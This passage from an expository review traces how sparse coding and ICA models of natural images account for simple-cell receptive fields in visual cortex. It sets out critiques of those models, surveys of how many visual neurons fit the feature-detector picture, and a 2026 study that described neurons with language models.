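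Part of this predictability comes from correlations between pairs of pixels, which weaken with distance. The power spectrum captures the same correlations as the strength of the image's component waves at each spatial frequency. In natural images, power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency reduces the power to about a quarter. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some propose that scenes look statistically the same at every magnification, some that edges themselves have a 1/f² spectrum, and others that the distribution of the sizes and distances of objects is responsible.

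The power spectrum does not record how the waves line up. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases all agree at the position of the edge. If we keep the power at each frequency but randomise the phases, we get something like a picture of clouds, with no edges or contours. Conversely, a "whitened" image, in which every frequency has equal power, still shows obvious lines and edges.

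Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated the same limitation of pairwise statistics with a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then generated a new picture with those statistics. The new picture contained no lines. When they matched the statistics of whole 3×3 blocks, the lines reappeared. A method that uses only pairs misses lines because detecting that three points lie on a line requires looking at all three at once.

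The retina and LGN can remove many pairwise correlations, but the edges remain. In 1987 David Field showed that Gabor filters pick up this remaining structure. On natural images their outputs are usually close to zero and occasionally very large, so the distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian. Field called this property sparseness. When he varied the shape of the filters to minimize the fraction of substantial responses, the best shapes fell within the range found in simple cells. But Field had assumed Gabor functions from the start, so the result did not show whether an algorithm without that assumption would arrive at them.

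### Why principal components analysis fails

The obvious algorithm to try is principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of images varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The outputs along these directions are uncorrelated. But PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. If these depend only on the distance and direction between the two pixels, and not on where the pair lies in the image, then one valid set of components is sine waves that span the whole image and so have a precise frequency but no position.

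In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field applied PCA to 8×8 patches of natural scenes. Most of the 64 resulting components resembled no known receptive field in the cortex. The first few looked oriented, but only because they were made of a small number of low-frequency waves. Images with the same power spectrum but random phases have no edges, yet they gave components that looked identical to those from natural scenes, so PCA can't be responding to edges.

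Suppose two independent causes, *s* and *t*, each appear in 10% of images, with a value of 1 or −1. One pair of units outputs *s* and *t*. Another pair outputs the mixtures (*s* + *t*)/√2 and (*s* − *t*)/√2. In both pairs the outputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so pairwise statistics cannot distinguish the pairs. But the units that output *s* and *t* are active together in only 1% of images, while the mixed units are active together in 18%. On average, 0.2 units are active per image in the unmixed pair and 0.37 in the mixed pair. An algorithm that minimizes the average number of active units would therefore find the original causes, even without information about what they are.

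### Learning a sparse code

This was the idea behind Olshausen and Field's experiment, published in *Nature* in 1996. They modelled each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small patterns the same size as the patch:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢBᵢ(x, y)

Here I is the brightness at each pixel, Bᵢ is a basis function, and aᵢ is its coefficient, which measures how much of that pattern the patch contains. The basis functions stay the same from patch to patch and the coefficients change. We can think of each coefficient as the output of one unit.

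The algorithm minimises a cost with two parts:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢBᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ/s)

The first term sums the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction over all pixels. The second penalizes activity, where s is a scaling constant and β sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy. Together, the two terms are close to a mathematical version of Barlow's second dogma, which is about representing the input fully with few active cells.

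Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results. All three penalise activity less when it is concentrated in a few units. With |x|, for instance, coefficients of 1 and 0 give a total penalty of 1, while two coefficients of 0.71, which have the same sum of squares, give 1.41.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the basis functions stay fixed and the algorithm finds the best coefficients for a patch. Three influences act on each coefficient:

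1. It rises if its basis function matches the patch.
2. It falls if other active units have basis functions that overlap with its own.
3. The sparseness penalty pulls it towards zero.

Because of the second influence, these units can be silent even when their preferred patterns are present, unlike the weighted-sum units of the earlier examples. Suppose a patch is an exact copy of one basis function, and a second basis function has an overlap of 0.8 with it. Weighted sums would give outputs of 1 and 0.8. But coefficients of 1 and 0 already reconstruct the patch perfectly, so the second unit ends up silent even though its pattern matches the patch well.

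In the second step, the algorithm adjusts the basis functions. It subtracts the reconstruction from each patch to get the residual, then multiplies the residual by each unit's coefficient. It averages this product over many patches, scales the average by a small learning rate, and adds the result to that unit's basis function. The basis functions of active units thus take on some of what the code missed. The algorithm also rescales the basis functions so that all the coefficients keep the same variance. Otherwise it could lower the penalty just by making the basis functions larger and the coefficients smaller.

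Olshausen and Field first tested their algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from sums of a few random pixels, gratings from sums of a few gratings, and Gabor functions from sums of a few Gabor functions. This control shows that the algorithm learns oriented, localised filters only from some kinds of input.

For the main experiment, they used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 pixels square. They filtered the photographs to even out the power across frequencies and remove the finest detail, then took 16×16-pixel patches. They started 192 basis functions at random values and updated them after every 100 patches. The functions stabilised after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

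Almost all the resulting functions were localised, oriented and tuned to a limited range of frequencies, and together they covered the full range of positions, orientations and scales. To compare the functions with cells, Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's receptive field with small spots, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done, and found that the fields closely resembled the basis functions in form.

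| Measure | Learned code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bandwidth | 1.1 octaves | about 1.5 in simple cells |
| Length divided by width | 1.3 | about 2 in simple cells |
| Entropy per coefficient | 4.0 bits | 4.6 before training |
| Kurtosis | 20 | 7 before training |

An octave is a doubling of frequency, so in a band 1.1 octaves wide, the highest frequency is a little over twice the lowest. Entropy measures how unpredictable a coefficient is, and kurtosis measures how peaked and long-tailed its distribution is. Entropy fell and kurtosis rose, which indicates a sparser code. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The coefficients of the random functions already had a kurtosis of 7 because the penalty makes the coefficients of any set of functions somewhat sparse.

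Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse were together enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. This was a considerable success, since the cost function has no term for edges or orientation. Their model didn't explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement, or how complex cells work, and they described both as remaining challenges. Interpretability researchers later used sparse autoencoders to apply much the same objective to the activations of artificial networks.

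### Independent components

If edges are the sparse elements of natural images, other algorithms should find them too. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent. Independence is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated, because knowing one output must give no information about another. Their algorithm passes each filter's output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the results.

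They took 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four photographs and compared three sets of 144 filters, each of which made the outputs uncorrelated:

| Method | Typical filter | Mean kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | wave across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetrical whitening (ZCA) | one-pixel centre with a surround | 4.5 |
| ICA | localised, mostly oriented edge filter | 10.04 |

These results fit the trade-off between position and frequency. PCA filters are localized in frequency and ZCA filters in position, while ICA filters fall between the two, like Gabor functions. The ZCA filters roughly resemble the receptive fields of retinal and LGN cells.

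The two methods are not fully independent, though. By choosing an S-shaped function, Bell and Sejnowski effectively assume that the independent components are sparse, and they attribute the similarity between their results and Olshausen and Field's to the sparseness of both codes. The agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the details of one program, but it doesn't show that unrelated principles lead to the same result.

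For a more careful comparison with real cells, van Hateren and van der Schaaf ran ICA many times on 18×18 patches from a collection of 4,212 photographs and compared the distributions of filter properties with published measurements from macaques. The distributions matched for frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length and aspect ratio. However, they had rescaled the filters to fit the length data, so only the shape of the length distribution counts as a match. They think this suggests that the variety among simple cells is an adaptation to natural images, not the result of sloppy development.

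One property clearly didn't match: simple cells have a wide range of preferred frequencies, while nearly all the ICA filters preferred frequencies close to the highest the pixel grid allowed. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought that adding time to the model would probably help, because in a preliminary analysis of video they found many filters tuned to low spatial frequencies and fast movement. Simoncelli and Olshausen report that ICA on short video clips also yields filters selective for the direction of movement, which addresses one of the gaps in the 1996 model.

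The filters also depended on the photographs. A series taken mostly by the waterside, with grass and reeds, produced noticeably different filters from a series taken in a wood. Natural scenes therefore include different environments for a cell to adapt to, and the best code for one may not be the best for another.

### Does orientation make the code more efficient?

An algorithm can find oriented filters even if they are not much better than the alternatives. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that ICA's oriented filters removed only about 3% more redundancy than a randomly chosen set of decorrelating filters, for both colour and grey images. Earlier estimates of how much more redundancy ICA removes than methods using only pairwise correlations had ranged from under 5% to over 100%.

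Eichhorn and colleagues also tested how accurately each code could reconstruct images from a limited number of bits, and ICA did worse than PCA. A statistical model with only two parameters, which ignores the shape of the filters, fitted the images better than the model behind ICA did. They concluded that orientation selectivity is unlikely to play a critical role in reducing redundancy.

This is a serious problem for the original efficiency argument, in which simple cells exist to remove redundancy. It is less of a problem for sparse coding, because a code with few active units saves energy even if it isn't much less redundant. But if the benefit is mainly that it saves energy, the fit between cells and scenes is evidence about the brain's energy use, and we'd need another argument to show that oriented filters are a good way to represent the world.

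Under either version, the algorithms optimise a whole set of filters for a chosen objective, which has no term for whether an individual filter corresponds to anything outside the image. In the artificial tests, the learned functions matched the real ingredients because Olshausen and Field had built the images by adding those ingredients together. But as Simoncelli and Olshausen point out, objects in photographs hide one another instead of adding up, so no linear code can make the filters' outputs fully independent. When one filter responds strongly, its neighbours' responses also tend to be large, whether positive or negative.

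They add that the efficient coding hypothesis "does not say anything about what information should be represented". What should be represented depends on what the animal has to do. An edge filter will respond to a predator's outline, but also to a shadow or a painted stripe, and a sparse code gives no reason to treat them differently. The results therefore support the claim that the tuning fits natural scenes (the second step of the feature-detector argument) much better than the claim that it is a good way to represent them (the third).

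### Differences in shape

The fit is also imperfect. When Ringach compared his 70 cells with the predictions of ICA and sparse coding, both theories produced receptive fields with too many stripes and very few of the blob-like, weakly oriented fields that are common in monkeys.

The 1996 results hinted at this. If bandwidth means the full width at half height, a Gabor function with a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves has a σ/λ of about 0.39, and one with 1.1 octaves has about 0.52, so a narrower bandwidth means more stripes. The comparison is rough because Olshausen and Field's figure describes the basis functions, not the receptive fields, but the discrepancy is in the same direction as Ringach's.

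Ringach didn't think his data refuted the theories. The predicted shapes depend on which photographs researchers choose, how they filter them and which algorithm they use, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. He also suggested that simple cells might not serve to represent the full image, or that squared error might be the wrong measure of a good reconstruction.

Later models have reduced the discrepancy. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011) accounts for the diverse shapes of simple-cell receptive fields using units that fire discrete spikes and learn only from signals available at each connection. An ideal sparse code would penalise the number of active units, however strongly each one responds, but researchers usually penalise |x|, partly because it makes the minimisation easier. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) considers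 alternatives to the |x| penalty. The receptive fields learned with these alternatives varied in how sharply they were tuned, as V1 cells do.

These results make the mismatch look more like a fault of particular models than of sparse coding in general. They also show that the theory is flexible, and if changing the penalty or the learning rule changes the predicted shapes, a good match is weaker evidence for the underlying principle. Many of the matches have also been loose. *Are receptive fields in visual cortex quantitatively consistent with efficient coding?* (Almasi, Cloherty and colleagues, 2017) described the similarities found in earlier studies as qualitative.

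It isn't clear how sparse cortical activity is. Simoncelli and Olshausen cite recordings in which V1 responses became sparser when the animal saw natural scenes, which supports the theory. But the 2011 paper on the spiking model notes that other experiments have found dense activity, and that there is no obvious absolute standard for calling a code sparse.

### Why are there so many cells?

The neuroscientist Li Zhaoping argues in *V1 and information coding* (2014) that efficient coding doesn't explain V1 at all and that V1 must be doing something else. Most of the redundancy in visual input is in pairwise correlations, and the retina has already removed much of it. Removing the remaining, higher-order redundancy would save little, and that redundancy holds much of the useful information about objects. V1 is also the largest area of the cortex and has far more cells than it would need to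 encode its input.

According to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, about 30 LGN cells in the macaque supply a patch of V1 containing about 3,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory cells, or more than 130 cortical cells for each LGN cell. By contrast, Olshausen and Field's original model had 192 units for image patches of 256 pixels, and linear ICA can't produce more filters than there are pixels.

Olshausen and Field responded by allowing more basis functions than the input has dimensions, which makes the code "overcomplete". In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they argued that sparseness then ensures that only the functions needed for a given image are active, as in the example of the two overlapping patterns. A brain could have a hundred times as many cells as inputs and still use few of them at any moment. Competition between overlapping units also makes their responses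 slightly non-linear, which might explain the weak non-linearities that physiologists observe in simple cells.

Noise is another reason to have extra cells. A code with no redundancy can't correct the errors of unreliable cells, so the most efficient code for noisy cells can be an overcomplete one. A 2022 review, *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, points out that cortical circuits have to operate on information as well as encode it, and the best format for that may take up more cells.

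These replies show that a large V1 is compatible with sparse coding, but not that sparse coding explains its size. Better evidence would be a prediction about something the theory wasn't designed to explain, and *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (2013) offers one. It notes that an overcomplete V1 seems to increase redundancy, but shows that a sparse coding model can predict how receptive fields change when animals grow up with abnormal visual input. This supports the idea that cells adapt to the statistics of what an animal sees, which is harder to derive from the uncertainty argument for Gabor functions.

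In *Vision* (2025), Zhaoping argues for an alternative theory in which the retina does the compression, reducing about a billion bits per second to about ten million, and V1 creates a map of which places should attract the gaze. The map's value at each place is the highest response among the V1 cells whose receptive fields cover it.

Her evidence includes an experiment in which people searched for a bar tilted differently from all the others. The display showed every bar to the left eye except one irrelevant bar, which it showed only to the right eye. People can't consciously tell which eye a bar comes from, but many V1 cells respond to only one eye, and no other visual area of the cortex has many such cells. When the irrelevant bar and the target were both 12 degrees from the centre of the display, 75% of first eye movements went to the irrelevant bar, compared with 50% when both were at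 7.3 degrees.

The experiment is good evidence that V1 influences where people look, but it doesn't rule out V1 also providing an efficient code for later stages. If Zhaoping is right about the map, this affects what a simple cell's activity means, because the map depends only on the strength of the largest response. A cell tuned to vertical edges and one tuned to horizontal edges would have the same effect on gaze if they fired equally strongly at the same place.

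## How much of the brain fits the simple-cell picture?

Simple cells are common in the cat's V1, but models built from their receptive fields leave much of V1's activity unexplained. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004), Olshausen and Field estimated that neuroscientists did not understand about 85% of what V1 does under natural conditions. They had published their own sparse-coding model of simple cells eight years earlier. They published a revised version of the 2004 paper, *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, in 2005.

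The estimate concerns how well a particular model predicts firing. A cell can fit that model poorly and still be a feature detector, as a cell that responds only to faces would. So we need to ask separately how many cells behave like simple cells and how many signal one describable thing.

### The 85% estimate

Olshausen and Field judged that physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of V1's cells, and that standard models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16%, which leaves roughly 85% of V1's function unexplained. The standard model is the simple cell on a 3×3 grid, except that it also sums over recent time and scales the result by the activity of neighbouring cells.

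The 40% figure reflects how physiologists chose which cells to record. They typically lowered an electrode while moving bars or gratings in front of the animal, and stopped when they found a cell that responded vigorously. Olshausen and Field estimated that this method missed 5 to 10% of cells because their impulses were too small to detect, another 5 to 10% because they seemed unresponsive, and 50 to 60% because they rarely fired. These estimates total 60 to 80%, which leaves 20 to 40% of cells, so they called 40% a generous figure.

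The estimate for rarely firing cells depends heavily on how firing rates are distributed. Suppose the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 impulse per second, and experimenters overlook every cell that fires less than once a second. They miss 63% of the cells, and the cells they record average 2 impulses per second, twice the true mean. If the true mean is 4 impulses per second, they miss only 22% with the same cutoff.

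Experimenters also had to choose their stimuli, because no experiment can try them all. An 8×8 patch with 64 grey levels can take 2³⁸⁴ forms, more than 10¹⁰⁰. Physiologists mostly used spots, bars and gratings, and a cell that responds best to something else will look weakly tuned or silent. Olshausen and Field argued that theories have a similar bias, because investigators who want to tell a story tend to report the cases a model explains and leave out the ones it gets wrong.

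A cell's response also depends on what surrounds its receptive field, which the simple-cell model mostly ignores. In a 1992 study of 122 monkey V1 cells, James Knierim and David Van Essen found that a textured background outside the receptive field reduced responses by 34% on average. For 41% of the cells, the reduction also depended on the background's orientation. Olshausen and Field cite an estimate that the LGN supplies less than 5% of the excitatory input to layer 4, lower than the 10% in the cat model described earlier. Most of the rest comes from the cortex, and a receptive-field map leaves it out.

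Finally, the models predicted responses to natural scenes poorly. With colleagues in Charles Gray's laboratory, Olshausen mapped the receptive fields of cells in anaesthetised cats and used the maps to predict the cells' responses to movies. For most cells, the correlation between predicted and real responses was well below 0.5, so the model explained less than a quarter of the variance. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.79, so a few cells did fit well.

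The 85% figure is a rough estimate that counts every unsampled cell as completely unexplained. If those cells behaved like the sampled ones, the unexplained share would be 60 to 70%. If they were all unexplained but physiologists had sampled only 20% of cells, it would be 92 to 94%. Even 60% is a large share. A 2005 review, *Do we know what the early visual system does?*, was more optimistic. It said that the mechanisms already in the models might turn out to be the only essential ones, and it described tests on natural movies as a goal of current research.

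### Are simple and complex cells separate classes?

Olshausen and Field also asked whether "simple" and "complex" are real categories or a product of stimulating cells with bars of light. Physiologists usually test this by drifting a striped grating across the receptive field. A simple cell fires in bursts, as each bright stripe reaches an excitatory region, while a complex cell fires more steadily. Dividing the size of the rhythmic part of the response by the average firing rate gives the cell's "relative modulation". In 1991 Bernt Skottun and colleagues pooled measurements from 1,061 cat cells and 513 monkey cells and found two clusters. Almost all cells with a relative modulation above 1 were simple by the older tests, and almost all those below 1 were complex.

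Two clusters can appear even if there is only one class of cell, as Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach argued in 2002. Suppose a cell's input is a constant plus a wave, and the cell fires in proportion to its input but can't fire at a negative rate. We can vary the size of the wave relative to the constant and calculate the relative modulation of the firing:

| Wave divided by constant | Relative modulation of firing |
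|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.52 |
| No constant | 1.57 |

Every input ratio above 2, however large, produces a relative modulation between 1.32 and 1.57. A smooth range of input ratios can therefore produce a cluster of apparently simple cells.

A measure that doesn't use gratings gives some support to the old division. In 2002 Igor Kagan and colleagues mapped the regions where 211 cells in alert monkeys responded to light bars and to dark bars, and calculated how much the two regions overlapped. The average overlap index was −0.04 for the cells they classed as simple and 0.82 for those they classed as complex. So the distinction may be real, although relative modulation is weak evidence for it. If the cells instead form a continuum, simple cells are at one end of it and there is no definite number of them.

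### Recording without choosing the cells

Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, followed up the audit with a less selective method. They inserted probes with 32 recording sites through all the layers of V1 in anaesthetised cats, showed the cats natural movies lasting 8 to 30 minutes, and kept all 103 cells that fired more than once a second on average. They then tried to predict whether each cell would fire in each 20-millisecond window.

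Their score was the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen window with an impulse above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. A flexible nonlinear model beat the linear filter on 94 of the 103 cells, but even its score stayed close to 0.5 for most of them. The share of cells that passed a threshold of 0.6, which Köster and Olshausen admit is arbitrary, varied by layer:

| Layer | Share of cells above 0.6 |
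|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 8% |

Receptive-field models seem to work best in layer 4, where most LGN input arrives, and worst in the deep layers. Some of the failure would occur with any model of the image alone, since the cells' responses to the same repeated clip changed considerably over a few minutes, apparently because the state of the cortex changed. The study also left out cells that fired less than once a second, the ones Olshausen and Field had most suspected physiologists of missing.

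The largest survey comes from the Allen Institute for Brain Science. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* explains that much of the foundational work on vision used stimuli that experimenters had tuned by hand for each cell, and that the field lacked large, unbiased surveys. The institute's scientists instead showed a fixed set of gratings, spots, photographs and movies to 243 awake mice. They recorded nearly 60,000 cells in six visual areas, using a protein that glows when a cell is active, and grouped the cells by which stimuli produced reliable responses.

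Most groups of cells responded to particular subsets of the stimuli, but the largest group responded reliably to none, and it made up a larger share of the cells in areas beyond V1. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, only about a tenth of the cells behaved as the textbook picture predicts.

This is strong evidence against the idea that nearly all visual cells are edge filters, but weaker evidence that the other nine-tenths have no describable preference, since a cell that didn't respond to these gratings and photographs might respond to something else. The glowing protein also misses some isolated impulses. When the institute later recorded from the same areas with electrodes, it found a larger share of responsive cells, though electrodes have their own bias towards active cells.

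### Mice, cats and monkeys

Mouse vision differs greatly from that of the cats and monkeys Hubel and Wiesel studied. Mice can't see stripes finer than about half a cycle per degree, while cats resolve stripes roughly ten times finer and macaques do better still. Neighbouring cells in mouse V1 often prefer quite different orientations, whereas in cats and monkeys they form orderly columns. Mice may still have columns of some kind, however. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* (Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues, 2025) reports clusters of layer 4 cells that prefer the eye on the same side of the head, and these clusters extend into the layers above and below.

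Michael Buice of the Allen Institute told Technology Networks that the aim was to learn how the cortex computes, whatever it is computing, much as different types of computer can run the same program. This is a reasonable defence of studying mice, but the fraction of cells that resemble simple cells depends on what the cortex computes, so a figure from the mouse can't stand in for one from the monkey. The cat isn't a safe guide to the monkey either, because monkeys have relatively few simple cells and have unoriented blobs, which cats lack.

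Some mouse cells that don't fit the textbook types still have a preference that can be described. In a 2026 study covered by the Bernstein Network, researchers at Stanford and Göttingen used deep networks to search for the images that best drive cells in mouse V1. They found cells with a two-part receptive field. In one part the pattern can shift without changing the response, as in a complex cell, and in the other it must stay in place, as in a simple cell. The two parts prefer different spatial frequencies. Andreas Tolias of Stanford told AZoLifeSciences, in *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026), that such cells carry the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

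A grating has the same spatial frequency everywhere, so experiments with gratings would not have revealed this preference. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) notes more generally that single V1 cells respond very specifically to different natural images, in ways that their responses to gratings or Gabor patches don't predict. These findings count against the simple-cell model but are compatible with each cell having a preferred feature, which may just be harder to guess.

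### Face cells and concept cells

The best candidates for feature detectors beyond V1 are face cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues used brain scans to find a patch of macaque cortex that responded to faces, then recorded from single cells there. Of the cells that responded to images, 97% were selective for faces.

A face cell generally responds to a combination of facial characteristics rather than to one person's face. In 2017 Chang and Tsao described each of a large set of faces by 50 numbers, which captured differences in shape and appearance, and recorded from 205 cells in monkeys. Each cell's firing rose roughly in proportion to one weighted combination of the numbers. If a face changed in a way that left the combination the same, the firing hardly changed, even when the new face looked quite different to a person.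 Each cell's firing therefore indicated a face's position along one direction in a space of faces, so one cell's activity couldn't identify a face, though the whole group's could.

"Concept cells" come closer to the grandmother cell. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One cell in the hippocampus fired for various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but hardly at all for pictures of animals, buildings or other celebrities. Another fired for photographs and drawings of Halle Berry and also for her written name, which shares no visual features with her face. The team recorded from 993 units, each a single cell or a small cluster. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person or thing.

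This is far more abstract than an oriented edge, but arithmetic counts against the literal grandmother cell. The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures. If a person knows 10,000 people and things, and each cell responds to only one of them, a given cell has less than a 1% chance of responding to any of the 94 pictures. But 13% of the recorded signals responded to at least one. The patients knew many of the people shown, which raised the odds, though probably not enough to explain a figure as high as 13%.

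In a more careful calculation in 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that each cell responds to 50 to 150 different things and that each thing activates up to about two million cells. When tested again the next day, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. How specific a cell seems therefore depends partly on which pictures the experimenter tries.

The hippocampus is also unlikely to be the final stage of perception, because people with severe damage to it still recognise faces and objects but struggle to form new memories. Concept cells may therefore be better evidence about how the brain stores and links memories than about how it sees.

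### Why mixed selectivity can be useful

Many cells respond to combinations of unrelated things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. The best-known evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and following rules. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from 237 cells in monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. On some trials the monkey had to recognise the sequence when it appeared again, and on others it had to reproduce it by looking at the objects. Many cells responded to a particular combination of object, position in the sequence and task, and these responses weren't just the sum of separate responses to each.

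A small example shows why a brain might benefit from this. Suppose a cue is present (1) or absent (0), the animal is doing task 1 or task 0, and a later cell must fire when exactly one of these two values is 1. The later cell fires if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.

| Cue | Task | Cell A (cue) | Cell B (task) | Cell C (both) | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
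| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With only cells A and B, no choice of weights works. The readout has to stay silent when both cells are silent, so its threshold can't be below zero. The weights on A and B must each exceed the threshold. But then their sum also exceeds it, and the readout wrongly fires in the last row. If we add cell C, which fires only when both values are 1, the weights 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 solve the problem.

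There are 16 ways to divide the four conditions into "fire" and "don't fire". A simple readout can produce 14 of them from A and B, and all 16 from A, B and C. C has to combine A and B nonlinearly. If it fired at the rate A + B, the readout could still produce only 14, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

Rigotti and colleagues found that a simple readout of the prefrontal cells could separate the 24 conditions in nearly every possible way when the monkey answered correctly, but in fewer ways when it made a mistake. This suggests that the monkeys used the mixing, although the evidence is correlational. They also removed each cell's average preference for any single variable from the data, and a readout of the whole population could still recover those variables, so cells that look uninformative individually can carry plenty of information together.

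Mixing can make a readout less reliable when the task changes. A readout trained to report the cue from cell A during one task will still work during the other, but one that relies on cells like C may not, because C responds to the cue in only one task. Keeping some cells with separate meanings can therefore help a brain generalise, in addition to saving energy as Whittington and Dorrell describe. We can label cell C "cue present during task 1", but real prefrontal cells combine more variables and respond by degrees, so a short label fits them less well.

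Neurons start mixing features well before the prefrontal cortex. V4 is an intermediate stage of the visual pathway where many cells encode the curvature of an object's outline. *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* reports that some cells there are jointly tuned to an outline's shape and blur.

Smell fits the simple-cell picture even less well. Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich (2025), in *Wider Than the Sky*, point out that a single smell receptor can respond to the surface area of one molecule, a chemical group on another and the size of a ring in a third. One receptor's activity therefore doesn't reveal which of these is present, and the brain has to compare many receptors. In the piriform cortex, which receives these signals, the set of cells that responds to a given odour also changes over time. Barwich and colleagues argue that Hubel and Wiesel's success made neuroscience too narrow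 for over fifty years. Smell is good evidence against treating V1 as a template for the whole brain, but it has little bearing on whether V1 itself contains feature detectors.

### Cells with two features

Franke, Karantzas and colleagues found that many visual cells fire at a moderate rate most of the time, but fire more for one kind of feature and less for a different one (*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, 2025). A simple cell also fires less when light falls in the wrong place, on the inhibitory regions of its receptive field, but a dual-feature cell fires less in response to a distinct feature.

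Suppose a cell normally fires 10 times a second, but its rate rises to 30 for round, glossy shapes and drops to 2 for fine grids. One sentence can fully describe this cell, but it isn't a detector in the usual sense, because a rate of 10 could mean that neither feature is present or that both are present and cancel out. Its firing rate is more like a position on a scale between the two features. Someone who looked only at the images that excite it most would not learn that fine grids suppress it.

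### Describing monkey cells in words

The most ambitious recent case for readable cells is a May 2026 study. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to write a short verbal description of each of 438 V1 cells and 205 V4 cells in macaques. They worked with "digital twins", deep networks trained on recordings to predict how each cell would respond to any image. The procedure had four steps:

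1. The twin predicted the cell's response to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers kept the 15 with the highest predictions. For cells with enough baseline firing, they also kept the 15 with the lowest.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, used detailed captions of each set of 15 photographs to write a short description of what they had in common.
3. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, made new pictures based on the description.
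4. A program shifted, turned and resized each new picture to suit the receptive field, and the twin predicted the cell's response.

If the description was right, the new pictures should produce extreme responses. As a control, the researchers adjusted random photographs in the same way. The table shows the percentage of cells for which the best picture reached each range of the cell's responses to natural images:

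| Area | Target range | From description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Top 5% | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1 | Top 1% | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1 | Bottom 5% | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| V4 | Top 5% | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4 | Top 1% | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4 | Bottom 5% | 97.6 | 13.3 |

The V1 descriptions mentioned oriented edges, spatial frequency and contrast, although nobody had told the language model to expect them. The V4 descriptions combined shape, colour and texture, as in an eye-like form with a bright highlight. Lad and colleagues think earlier studies may have underestimated how many cells are interpretable, because those studies tested each cell with only hundreds or thousands of images and could have missed what it responds to most strongly.

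Lad and colleagues kept only cells whose twin's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the real responses, which was 84% of the recorded V1 cells and 52% of those in V4. If we count the excluded cells as failures, the top-5% result falls to about 81% of V1 cells and 50% of V4 cells. These are lower bounds, because some of the excluded cells may well have clear preferences that the twin failed to learn.

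The test is also fairly lenient. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, and each description is based on 15 of them. A cell that responded strongly to two unrelated things, like a polysemantic unit in an artificial network, could pass with a description of only one. Lad and colleagues never showed the generated pictures to a monkey, though they note that a 2026 study by Willeke and colleagues checked similar twins against living animals. The twins, captions and pictures in Lad and colleagues' study all depend on models trained on similar photographs, which could make the method look better than it is. The random photographs partly control for this, since they went through the same twins and did much worse.

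V1 cells were harder to describe in words than V4 cells. Lad and colleagues compared how similar the cells' responses were to one another, and the pattern for the generated pictures correlated with the original pattern at 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1. They suggest that language is too coarse for features like exact orientation and spatial frequency, or that current models render these features badly. A Gabor function with five parameters still describes many V1 cells more precisely than a paragraph does.

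## Do trained networks form such detectors without being told to?

Gabor functions also describe many units in the first layer of image-recognition networks. A network learning to classify photographs receives only the images and their correct labels, so nothing in its training rewards orientation or sparseness. These units are therefore evidence for the descriptive reading of the simple-cell analogy, at least for early layers.

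### First-layer filters

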